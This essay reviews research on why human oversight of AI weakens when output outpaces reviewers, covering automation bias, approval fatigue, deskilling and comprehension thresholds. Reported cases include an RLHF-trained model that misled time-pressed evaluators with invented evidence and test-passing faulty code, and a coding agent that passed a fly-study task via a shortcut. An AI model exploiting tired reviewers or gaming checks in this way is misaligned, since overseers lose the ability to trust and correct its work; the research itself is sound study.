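# How human oversight weakens when AI output exceeds people's ability to judge it

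## What it takes to judge AI-produced work

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system produces and can correct it, reject it or stop the system. The person may be a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked up, a caseworker considering a recommended decision, a programmer reviewing code that an AI agent wrote, or a tenant who has asked a chatbot to explain a lease. Organisations and lawmakers rely on these checks because AI systems make mistakes, some of which do serious harm. The checks work only if the person can tell good work from bad, and AI systems now produce a great deal of work that is too long or too difficult, or arrives too fast, for the people responsible for it to judge. Researchers disagree about why oversight weakens under those conditions, how much it weakens, and what might restore it.

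### The overseer's job

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically someone with the authority to influence the system's actions or their consequences. The overseer is often the system's user rather than a separate inspector. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) treats overseeing as a role that one person can combine with others. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrules one of its findings is both user and overseer.

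Judging AI-produced work requires knowledge of the subject and information to apply it to. If an AI-written summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause, a reader who is to catch the omission needs to have the contract as well as the summary, notice that the clause is missing, and understand that it matters. Gaube and colleagues list these as separate preconditions of monitoring (the availability, detection and interpretation of information).

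The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, compares two tasks on the same photograph in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A reviewer can confirm at a glance that the photograph shows a person driving, but needs judgement and more time to decide whether the driver is committing an offence. The reviewer must also pay attention throughout, which is hard when the work is dull.

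Finally, the overseer needs the authority to reject a result they judge to be wrong. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

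Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list through philosophy. They argue that an effective overseer has causal power (can change the outcome), epistemic access (knows enough about the situation), self-control (can decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (wants to reduce the risk). Intentions are easy to forget, but a skilled reviewer with plenty of time will catch little if the employer counts only how many files they finish.

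Here, "ability to judge" means how reliably a person can tell acceptable AI work from defective work, given their knowledge, time and tools. It depends on the situation as well as the person. An accountant who can judge a set of figures well with the ledgers and a free day may judge them badly with only a one-page summary and ten minutes.

### Four ways the ability falls short

The concern predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described it in process plants and aircraft, where engineers had automated control and left an operator to watch. Designers wanted to remove the operator because people are unreliable, yet they left that same person the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic control failed. Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in the monitoring. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the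 job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. When a computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" and warned that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

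One way human oversight can fail is that attention lapses when little happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, whose job was to supervise the car, was watching a television show on a phone. The driver needed no special expertise to recognise a person in the road, but did need to be paying attention.

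Understanding fades more slowly. People recall knowledge well only if they use it often, and they also need a current picture of what they are supposed to control. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A programmer who has approved an AI system's changes to a codebase for six months without close review may be out of practice at reading such code and out of touch with what the program now contains.

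A reviewer may be able to judge any one piece of AI-produced work but not have time to read it all. At 250 words a minute, a person needs more than thirteen hours to read 200,000 words, even without looking anything up. A team of AI agents can produce that much in a morning. Social media moderators already face a similar pressure, with seconds to assess each item that software has flagged.

AI-produced work is beyond a reviewer's expertise when reading it more would not help them judge it. A shop owner, for example, can read an AI-written analysis of a tax treaty five times and be no closer to knowing whether it is right.

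These problems need different remedies. A break or an alarm may help a reviewer whose mind has wandered, and regular practice may help one who has lost touch with the work. Extra staff can help when there is too much to review. None of this does much for the shop owner, who needs a tax lawyer or some other way to establish the right answer. Real cases often combine these problems. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe, and its providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors. According to the EDPS, many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

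### Hits and false alarms

A reviewer can accept a defective item or reject a sound one, so it takes two numbers to describe how well someone reviews. The hit rate is the share of defective items that the reviewer catches. If a chatbot's translation of a letter contains ten mistakes and a proofreader finds seven, the hit rate is 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The proofreader raises a false alarm by "correcting" a phrase that was already right.

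Both terms come from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to design tests in which candidates check AI-written drafts. They combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

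d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound items has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A second, more suspicious reviewer who catches 95% of errors but rejects 40% of sound items has a d′ of about 1.9. The second reviewer is slightly worse at telling good work from bad, and catches more errors mainly by objecting more. Peh and colleagues warn that a test scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so they place true but surprising statements beside the errors.

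### How reviewers come to approve defective work

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a driver might pass a "road closed" sign because the satnav route goes straight on. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) links this bias to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

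*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors when the software's alerts were correct, and 86.6% more when they were incorrect. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. This last result matters most for oversight because the software gave participants no bad advice to follow. They seem to have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the prescription was safe.

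Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked well. Someone reads the first dozen sets of AI-written meeting minutes closely, finds nothing wrong, and files the next thirty unread. Unlike the driver in the earlier example, who had contrary evidence in plain view, this person never looked for any. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and they regard it and automation bias as overlapping products of the same attentional processes. Rereading accurate minutes takes time away from other work, and Sterz and colleagues accept that it can be rational to look elsewhere when a system performs reliably. But someone who files minutes unread will miss an error when a set records the wrong decision.

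Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. After ten years of satnav, a driver whose phone dies may be unable to find their way across their own city. The first people to monitor automated plants relied on their experience of running them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the next generation would never have that experience.

Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining its substance, as when a manager signs forty expense claims in the five minutes before a meeting because software has already marked them as compliant. It can happen even when reviewers are attentive and skilled. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS reports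 that many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

### Why approval figures cannot show which is happening

Organisations usually know how many items a reviewer approved and rejected, but seldom how many of the approved items were wrong. They therefore can't tell from the record how well the reviewer judged the work.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 items, 50 of them wrong, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer never rejects a sound one. If the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong items, they reject 40 and miss 10. A year later, the reviewer rejects only 15 items out of 1,000. The reviewer may now be catching only 30% of the 50 wrong items and missing 35. Or the company may have installed a better AI system that makes only 16 errors, of which the reviewer catches 15.

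| Situation | Wrong items in 1,000 | Hit rate | Rejected | Approved | Wrong items approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI, good review | 50 | 80% | 40 | 960 | 10 |
| Original AI, weak review | 50 | 30% | 15 | 985 | 35 |
| Better AI, good review | 16 | 94% | 15 | 985 | 1 |

The last two rows show the same record, 985 approvals and 15 rejections, but the customer receives 35 wrong items in one case and only one in the other. With false alarms, the same record can also come from a reviewer who catches 5 of the better system's 16 errors, misses the other 11, and wrongly rejects 10 sound items. The number of rejections depends on how many items are wrong, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it isn't enough to determine all three.

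The cheerful explanation requires the reviewer to go from catching 80% of errors to catching 94% while errors become less than a third as common. AI systems do improve, but research on visual search suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammogram readers looked for the same breast cancers in two settings. They missed 12% of them when cancers were common and 30% when cancers were as rare as in ordinary screening. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity typically lowers both hits and false alarms, which suggests that people demand more evidence before reporting a target and also give up the search sooner.

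Some of that caution is rational. In the model that Peh and colleagues use, the strength of evidence needed to justify a rejection rises in proportion to the ratio of sound items to defective ones, as long as the harm from each kind of mistake stays the same. In the example, the ratio rises from 19 to 1 with the original AI to about 61 to 1 with the better one, so the reviewer should require about three times as much evidence before rejecting an item. A reviewer can therefore miss a larger share of errors without getting worse at telling good items from bad. The mammography figures don't establish how strongly rarity affects people who check text or code. To find out which row of the table describes a given workplace, someone has to learn what the reviewer missed, either by rechecking a sample of approved items or by planting known errors among the real items.

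## The view that supervising AI wears out the supervisor

One explanation for weakening oversight is that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the abilities that supervision requires. Agents are systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools, for example by editing files or running code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes this argument under the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper that applies decades of research on automation to agents and reports no new experiment.

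### How approving becomes a habit

The argument starts with the user, who wants the agent to finish a job but is also responsible for supervising it. Someone who asks an agent to reorganise a folder of tax records, for example, has to notice if it is about to delete something important. Many agents ask permission before they act, and a busy programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests in a day. Nearly all are harmless, so the user gets used to approving them.

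Mitchell and colleagues call it approval fatigue when people supervising AI stop paying close attention to what they approve. They explain it with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage the quick kind, and people do not easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task.

A person who only approves steps also loses what psychologists call "situation awareness", a grasp of what is going on in a system. After forty approvals, a user may not know which files the agent has changed. If the agent then asks to delete a folder, the right answer may depend on whether it has already copied the contents elsewhere, and the user has not been following closely enough to know. This is Bainbridge's irony applied to agents, since the person is least practiced and least informed when their judgment is needed. Mitchell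 and colleagues add that skills fade over longer periods of use, a claim with its own experimental literature.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct measurement of approval fatigue. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

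Approval fatigue would explain the decline, but the decline is the smaller part of the failure. Testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before it had much time to tire them. They may have been in the habit of clicking through approval prompts in their ordinary work, or cared less because the code was not their own. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just more inclined to approve.

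Some requests don't give even a rested reviewer enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including breaks, job rotation and better interfaces. Breaks and job rotation would not make that request easier to judge, though better interfaces might.

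### Shortcuts in place of reading

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They mostly reviewed the result afterwards, which was hard because they had not written the code. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the fix had altered something else.

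They coped by checking things that were easier to check than the code. Several read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, but a sensible plan does not show that the agent carried out every step or did nothing else. Others treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, so a calendar program may pass them all and still fail on 29 February. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have missed the same case in both the code and the tests.

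Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked wrong. When the work was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said every line "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues cite these shortcuts as evidence that people are becoming less able to oversee AI. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe them as "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations" to systems that produce too much to read. Passi is an author of both papers. The interviews are compatible with both descriptions. They record developers' own accounts from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether anyone used to review more carefully or how many errors the shortcuts let through. Some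 developers also reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

### How careless approval could shape the next system

Tired reviewers would do more damage if their approvals also changed the AI. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop in which a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version to produce more plans like it. That version writes more confident summaries and simpler plans, which give the next tired user less reason to question them. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and users approve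 work that is wrong.

The strength of the loop depends on what developers do with the approvals. If they check a sample against independent measures of oversight quality, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, they can find out when approval no longer indicates that output is correct. Developers also increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. This should weaken the loop, because tired users then supply less of the training signal, though Mitchell and colleagues see it as a further loss of human correction.

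*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an often-cited paper, tested one step in the loop using small models that are now several generations old. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human ratings of a model's answers, build an automatic scorer that imitates the ratings, and then train the model to score highly. The scorer repeats the raters' mistakes. If raters tend to approve confident arguments, the model can raise its score by sounding confident, whether or not it is right.

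Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

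Training raised approval in all three set-ups but barely improved correctness. The hit rates below cover questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Source of the training score | Rise in approval | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Imitated ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions | Imitated general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
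| Programs | Two simple tests per program | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540), so lack of effort does not explain the fall. The trained model's work was harder to judge. It invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some of its faulty programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote, so a developer who treats passed tests as proof would have approved them. The original model's faulty programs typically failed the first test.

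Later work undermined the training half of the experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examined the code and found that it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) down to the first 482. The paper estimates that 86–88% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. The automatic scorer never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible, which could teach the model to persuade but gave it little chance to learn to be right.

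Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the set-up based on general chatbot preferences. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model's score no longer rose while its accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but the original pattern did not return, so missing text may not fully explain that pattern. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

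Wen's team defended the design as realistic in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies cut training text to save computing power, and that people with limited time cannot check long documents either. The second point describes hurried human judges fairly, but it does not justify withholding the text from the model that has to answer. The experiment still shows that people with a few minutes to check approved more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right, but it is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

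The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products trained on user feedback. They distinguish user feedback from that of paid evaluators, which Wen and colleagues set out to study. This distinction helps Mitchell and colleagues' argument, because the loop they describe depends on approvals from ordinary users.

### What careful oversight took in one laboratory

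In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed scientists at a computational biology laboratory who test how well coding agents perform ordinary research tasks. These scientists have both the expertise and a reason to examine the agents' work closely. Passi and Singh describe three kinds of oversight: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent before it starts.

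The case for auditing came from an experiment on fruit flies. An agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used only a single fly. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

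The lead researcher monitored the work with a simple graph of the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines do not, something has already gone wrong. But the graph can look normal while the analysis is wrong. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting will attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the code will still run without an error.

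When steering the agent, the team had to decide how much to tell it. An agent given brief instructions has to choose more of the method itself and may choose badly. Detailed instructions require the scientist to do much of the thinking first, and the team worried that this would "smuggle a solution" into their test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but cost more to run.

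Even a complete record can be too long to use. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five AI agents worked together to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The answer was just two city names, but the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The fieldwork shows how much a competent overseer has to know and do, but it does not follow anyone's performance over time, so it cannot show that the work wears people down. It may even suggest that some kinds of oversight maintain people's skills. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer is more plausible for passive approval than for active investigation. A scientist who reconstructs an agent's method is using their knowledge of flies and statistics, whereas a user who clicks "approve" fifty times practises very little.

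### Whether checking less is a sensible choice

People may check less because they have learned that checking is rarely worth the time. Suppose one command in 2,000 is harmful and takes two hours to fix. Reading all 2,000 carefully, at 15 seconds each, would take more than eight hours, so the user saves time by approving everything and repairing the damage. But the reading is worth the time if the harmful command would wipe a company's customer database.

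Some evidence suggests that users do direct their attention in this way. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Rejecting a poor plan can save hours of wasted work, while most individual commands are routine. An Anthropic study published in February 2026 also found that experienced users supervise differently. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt the agent slightly more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seems unusual. They may also interrupt more because they set the agent harder tasks, and the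 figures do not show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

However, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, approving familiar requests without much thought and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. Agents are also changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

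A more serious difficulty is that users need to know how often an agent fails before they can decide how much to check, but someone who has stopped checking learns only about the obvious failures. They would never learn about the fly that stood in for the group, because its result was within the margin. They count each failure they miss as a success, so the agent seems more reliable than it is. Passi and Singh make the related argument that complacency can make a highly reliable agent harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

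Users who check less because they are tired should respond differently to higher stakes than users who are sensibly saving effort. A user who has been saving effort should start reading carefully again on learning that the next command affects a live database. A user who is worn out, or has lost track of what the agent has done, should improve less until they have rested or caught up. Anthropic's experiment did not make this comparison. A tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another harmless one, and may also be tired.

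## The view that oversight fails below a minimum of understanding

Paying closer attention does not help reviewers who do not understand the work, such as the shop owner with the tax treaty. In *Position* (2026), Lin, Ge and colleagues argue that oversight requires a minimum understanding of the task, and that people without it can still click "approve" or "reject" but cannot govern what the system does. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they report no experiment.

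### The Cognitive Integrity Threshold

When an AI system supplies the reasoning as well as the answer, a person's results can improve while their understanding of the task gets worse. Lin and colleagues call this the Capability–Comprehension Gap. A doctor who used to work towards a diagnosis now reads a finished one and decides whether it sounds right, and so gets less practice at weighing alternatives and asking what evidence is missing. People also stop checking sooner when the text is fluent, because an answer that sounds right feels finished. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the way the work is organised rather than to laziness.

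The Cognitive Integrity Threshold is the minimum understanding a person in a particular role must keep to oversee the AI's work. They must be able to find errors that fluent writing conceals (verification), rebuild the reasoning without the AI when something goes wrong (reconstruction), and recognise when to stop or call someone else (boundary awareness). Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. That seems too strict, because a junior doctor who sees that a recommendation contradicts a blood test can still prevent harm by calling a consultant, even without being able to work out which is wrong.

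In their abstract, Lin and colleagues give a different list: verification capacity, "comprehension-preserving interaction" and institutional support. Comprehension-preserving interaction means software that keeps the user thinking, for example by asking a doctor for a provisional diagnosis before showing the AI's. Institutional support includes time to check, and targets that do not penalize people for taking it. Both are ways to maintain understanding, but a hospital could provide them and still have doctors below the threshold, so it would need to test whether its doctors meet it.

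### How the threshold differs from bias, complacency and deskilling

Lin and colleagues distinguish the threshold from three other problems because each calls for a different remedy. One of these, automation bias, concerns how someone behaves when making a decision. A programmer may accept nearly everything an AI system suggests and still be able to diagnose the code when it fails. A more suspicious colleague may question every suggestion yet understand the code less each month. A warning not to trust the AI might help the first programmer, but the second needs to relearn the code.

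An alarm can interrupt complacency, but an operator who responds at once still has to work out what has gone wrong and what to do about it.

Deskilling is harder to separate from the threshold. Lin and colleagues say that overseers don't need full manual skill, so a programmer doesn't have to remember syntax and a doctor doesn't have to be able to diagnose patients without AI. But the tests they propose for doctors include listing the possible diagnoses for a case without help, which is a large part of diagnosis. The distinction between manual skill and the understanding needed for oversight works better for syntax, since a programmer can forget it and still understand what a program does.

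The threshold is also described as understanding that people "retain", which assumes they once had it. *Epistemological Debt* (2026), a paper on software engineering, distinguishes people who have the competence but turn their attention elsewhere from people who never acquired it. A graduate who has always programmed with AI may start below the threshold, and refresher drills will not help someone who never learned the skills.

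### A developer in an outage

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to fail suddenly, because AI assistance makes up for missing understanding until something unusual happens. Suppose the developer responsible for an online shop's checkout spends a year approving an AI agent's changes to it. One change makes the site resend a payment request if the payment company has not answered within ten seconds. The change is sensible, the tests pass and customers notice nothing. Nobody has had a reason to ask the developer how the checkout now works, and the developer could not explain it.

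On the busiest day of the year, the payment company takes twelve seconds to answer. The site now sends every request at least twice, which slows the payment company further and causes more resending. Orders stop. The developer asks the agent for help, and it proposes adding servers to speed up the site. The developer approves. The new servers send even more payment requests, which makes the outage worse.

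A developer who understood the checkout would know it resends requests, suspect a loop and switch the resending off. Failing that, they might at least close the checkout and call the payment company. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of failure as debugging that "collapses into re-delegation", meaning the person's only response to a problem with the AI's work is to ask the AI again.

Asking again often works, though. If the agent had found the loop, the developer's ignorance would have done no harm that day. Lin and colleagues reply that better AI removes the common failures, which gave people chances to practise, but leaves rare failures with serious consequences. This reply is persuasive only if a well-prepared person could have resolved some of those rare failures when the AI could not. They do not estimate how many such failures there are.

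### Whether the decline is sudden or gradual

The developer's understanding may have declined steadily while nothing tested it, so a sudden outage does not show that it collapsed. Suppose a team can diagnose 80% of serious outages in its first year with an agent, and the share falls by 15 points a year, to 20% in the fifth. If the only serious outages are one in year one and one in year five, there is a 64% chance that the team diagnoses the first but not the second, which would look like a collapse even though the decline was steady.

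Lin and colleagues make the stronger claim that as people's understanding declines, oversight often collapses at a threshold instead of weakening in proportion. To test this, researchers would have to measure many people's understanding, have them solve problems of varying difficulty without AI, and see whether success drops sharply at some point. No published study appears to have done this.

*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the closest evidence, an experiment in which 78 novice programmers had up to 90 minutes to build a course enrolment website. One group worked without AI, another used it freely, and a third had to explain AI-written code to a second AI system before adding it. Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI, planted a bug and gave participants 30 minutes to fix it. The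 bug made the site show a student as enrolled before the database had saved the enrolment, so the course could vanish when the page reloaded.

| Group | Average website score | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Free use of AI | 92% | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with required explanations | 89% | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups built websites of similar quality but differed in how well they coped without AI, which supports the claim that assistance can hide a lack of understanding. The study does not establish a threshold, because each participant either fixed a single bug or did not, and three group averages cannot show whether ability drops suddenly or gradually as understanding declines. The participants were also new to the programming framework, so those who failed had probably never understood the code. The study may also overstate the benefit of explaining,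 because the software specifically asked how the code handled "state updates", which is close to what the bug broke.

Mathematical models help to show what would have to be true for ability itself to collapse. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability of workers or organisations to cope with unfamiliar problems. This capacity grows when people explore problems for themselves and decays when they do not:

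rate of change of z = η s z^γ (1 − z) − ρ (1 − s) z

Capacity (z) and the amount of exploration (s) are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and η and ρ are the rates of learning and forgetting. The exponent γ determines whether there is a cliff. If γ is above 1, a weak group struggles to rebuild, for example because it has no mentors left. If γ is between 0 and 1, rebuilding from a low level is relatively easy. The table shows where capacity settles if it starts high, using Battu's illustrative rates (η = 4, ρ = 1).

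| Exploration (s) | Long-run capacity if γ = 2 | Long-run capacity if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.38 |

When γ = 2, capacity falls toward zero once exploration drops below 0.5, whereas it declines smoothly when γ = 0.5. Battu gives reasons to expect γ to exceed 1 but does not estimate it from data, so the predicted collapse rests on an assumption. Under the same assumption, people who give up AI too late may not regain the capacity they lost, though at Battu's rates this happens only if capacity has fallen below about 5% of its maximum. In the model, AI can also raise capacity by encouraging people to explore.

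Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, also predict a collapse, but their threshold is a level of AI capability rather than a minimum of human understanding. In their simulations, human capability, measured from 0 to 1, falls from above 0.8 to 0.16 as AI improves from just under 80% to 90% of expert performance. People delegate more to the better system and so practise less.

Park and colleagues compared how well their threshold model and several others fit average maths scores in the OECD's international school tests, which fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. Their model beat a smooth S-shaped decline by 1.7 points on AIC, a standard measure of fit, but a gap below 2 carries little weight. There are only seven data points, and a gradual decline explains them about as well. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that comes from their model and that nobody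 has yet observed.

### Setting a minimum for a role

Organisations can set a minimum without settling this dispute. Eyesight often worsens gradually, yet drivers have to meet a fixed standard, which reflects how much risk lawmakers will accept. A minimum for overseers could likewise reflect how much risk an organisation will accept.

Lin and colleagues suggest specifying what a person in the role must understand, how to test that understanding without AI, and what failure would look like. In the online shop, the company might require the developer to explain which outside services the checkout relies on, what happens when each slows down, and how to undo the latest change. It could then plant a fault in a copy of the site and see whether the developer finds it. If the developer does poorly, the company could use Gaube and colleagues' distinction between having information, noticing it and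 interpreting it to decide what to fix. For example, a developer who never sees the payment company's response times needs a better display before more training.

This template does not set a pass mark, so the company has to decide which faults the developer must handle, how quickly, and how many misses it can tolerate. The answer depends partly on who else is available. If a payments engineer always answers the phone within five minutes, the developer may need to know little more than when to call. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes three tiers of required understanding for people who develop AI, with independent auditors checking that they meet the requirements.

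If the people in a role cannot reach the minimum understanding, Lin and colleagues recommend redesigning the software, changing the role or moving responsibility to someone who can. They object to blaming a person for errors that the job gave them no realistic chance of catching. There is little evidence on how to keep people above the minimum. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study outside the classroom has traced which practices prevent people from losing that understanding.

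### When checking needs little competence

The minimum understanding needed for oversight also depends on whether the task has an easy check. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) uses university mathematics to distinguish "bounded" checks, which confirm an answer without redoing the work, from "unbounded" checks, which require roughly as much competence as doing the work.

For example, checking an eigenvector takes less work than finding one. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Suppose an AI system claims that the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has the eigenvector (1, −1) with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) again, so the eigenvalue is 1 and the claim is wrong. This check takes four multiplications and two additions, while finding the eigenvectors from scratch means solving a quadratic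 equation and then two sets of linear equations. Osano writes at one point that a student who could not find the eigenvectors could not run this check, which is hard to reconcile with the distinction between finding and checking.

Osano's other example is a fishery. In a common model, a fish stock P grows by rP(1 − P/K) a year, where r is the growth rate and K is the largest stock the lake can support. The largest catch the stock can replace each year is rK/4. If r is 0.4 and K is 10,000 tonnes, this is 1,000 tonnes, and an AI system that gives this answer has made no mathematical error. But if the lake supports only 9,000 tonnes, the limit is 900, and catching 1,000 a year eventually wipes out the fish. Even if the estimates are right, a bad year that pushes the stock below 5,000 tonnes leads to the same result unless people reduce the catch. Redoing the arithmetic would only confirm the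 answer. To object, a checker has to know that the estimates are uncertain and that the maximum leaves no margin for error.

This is a problem for Lin and colleagues, who want people to be able to oversee work without having the full skill to do it. That is realistic for checking the eigenvector, but judging the fishery model takes almost as much expertise as building it. Osano concludes that students should build their understanding before they delegate, and then delegate only what they can verify independently. Nobody has tested this approach, and Osano accepts that it depends on whether people have to do the work themselves to gain the understanding that checking requires, which is still an open question.

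### Where organisations stand

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, classify organisations instead of individuals. They interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and government about the use of generative AI in software. They used the interviews to build a "health check" with eight scales of five levels each. One scale describes human oversight and another how well the organisation sustains its workforce's capability.

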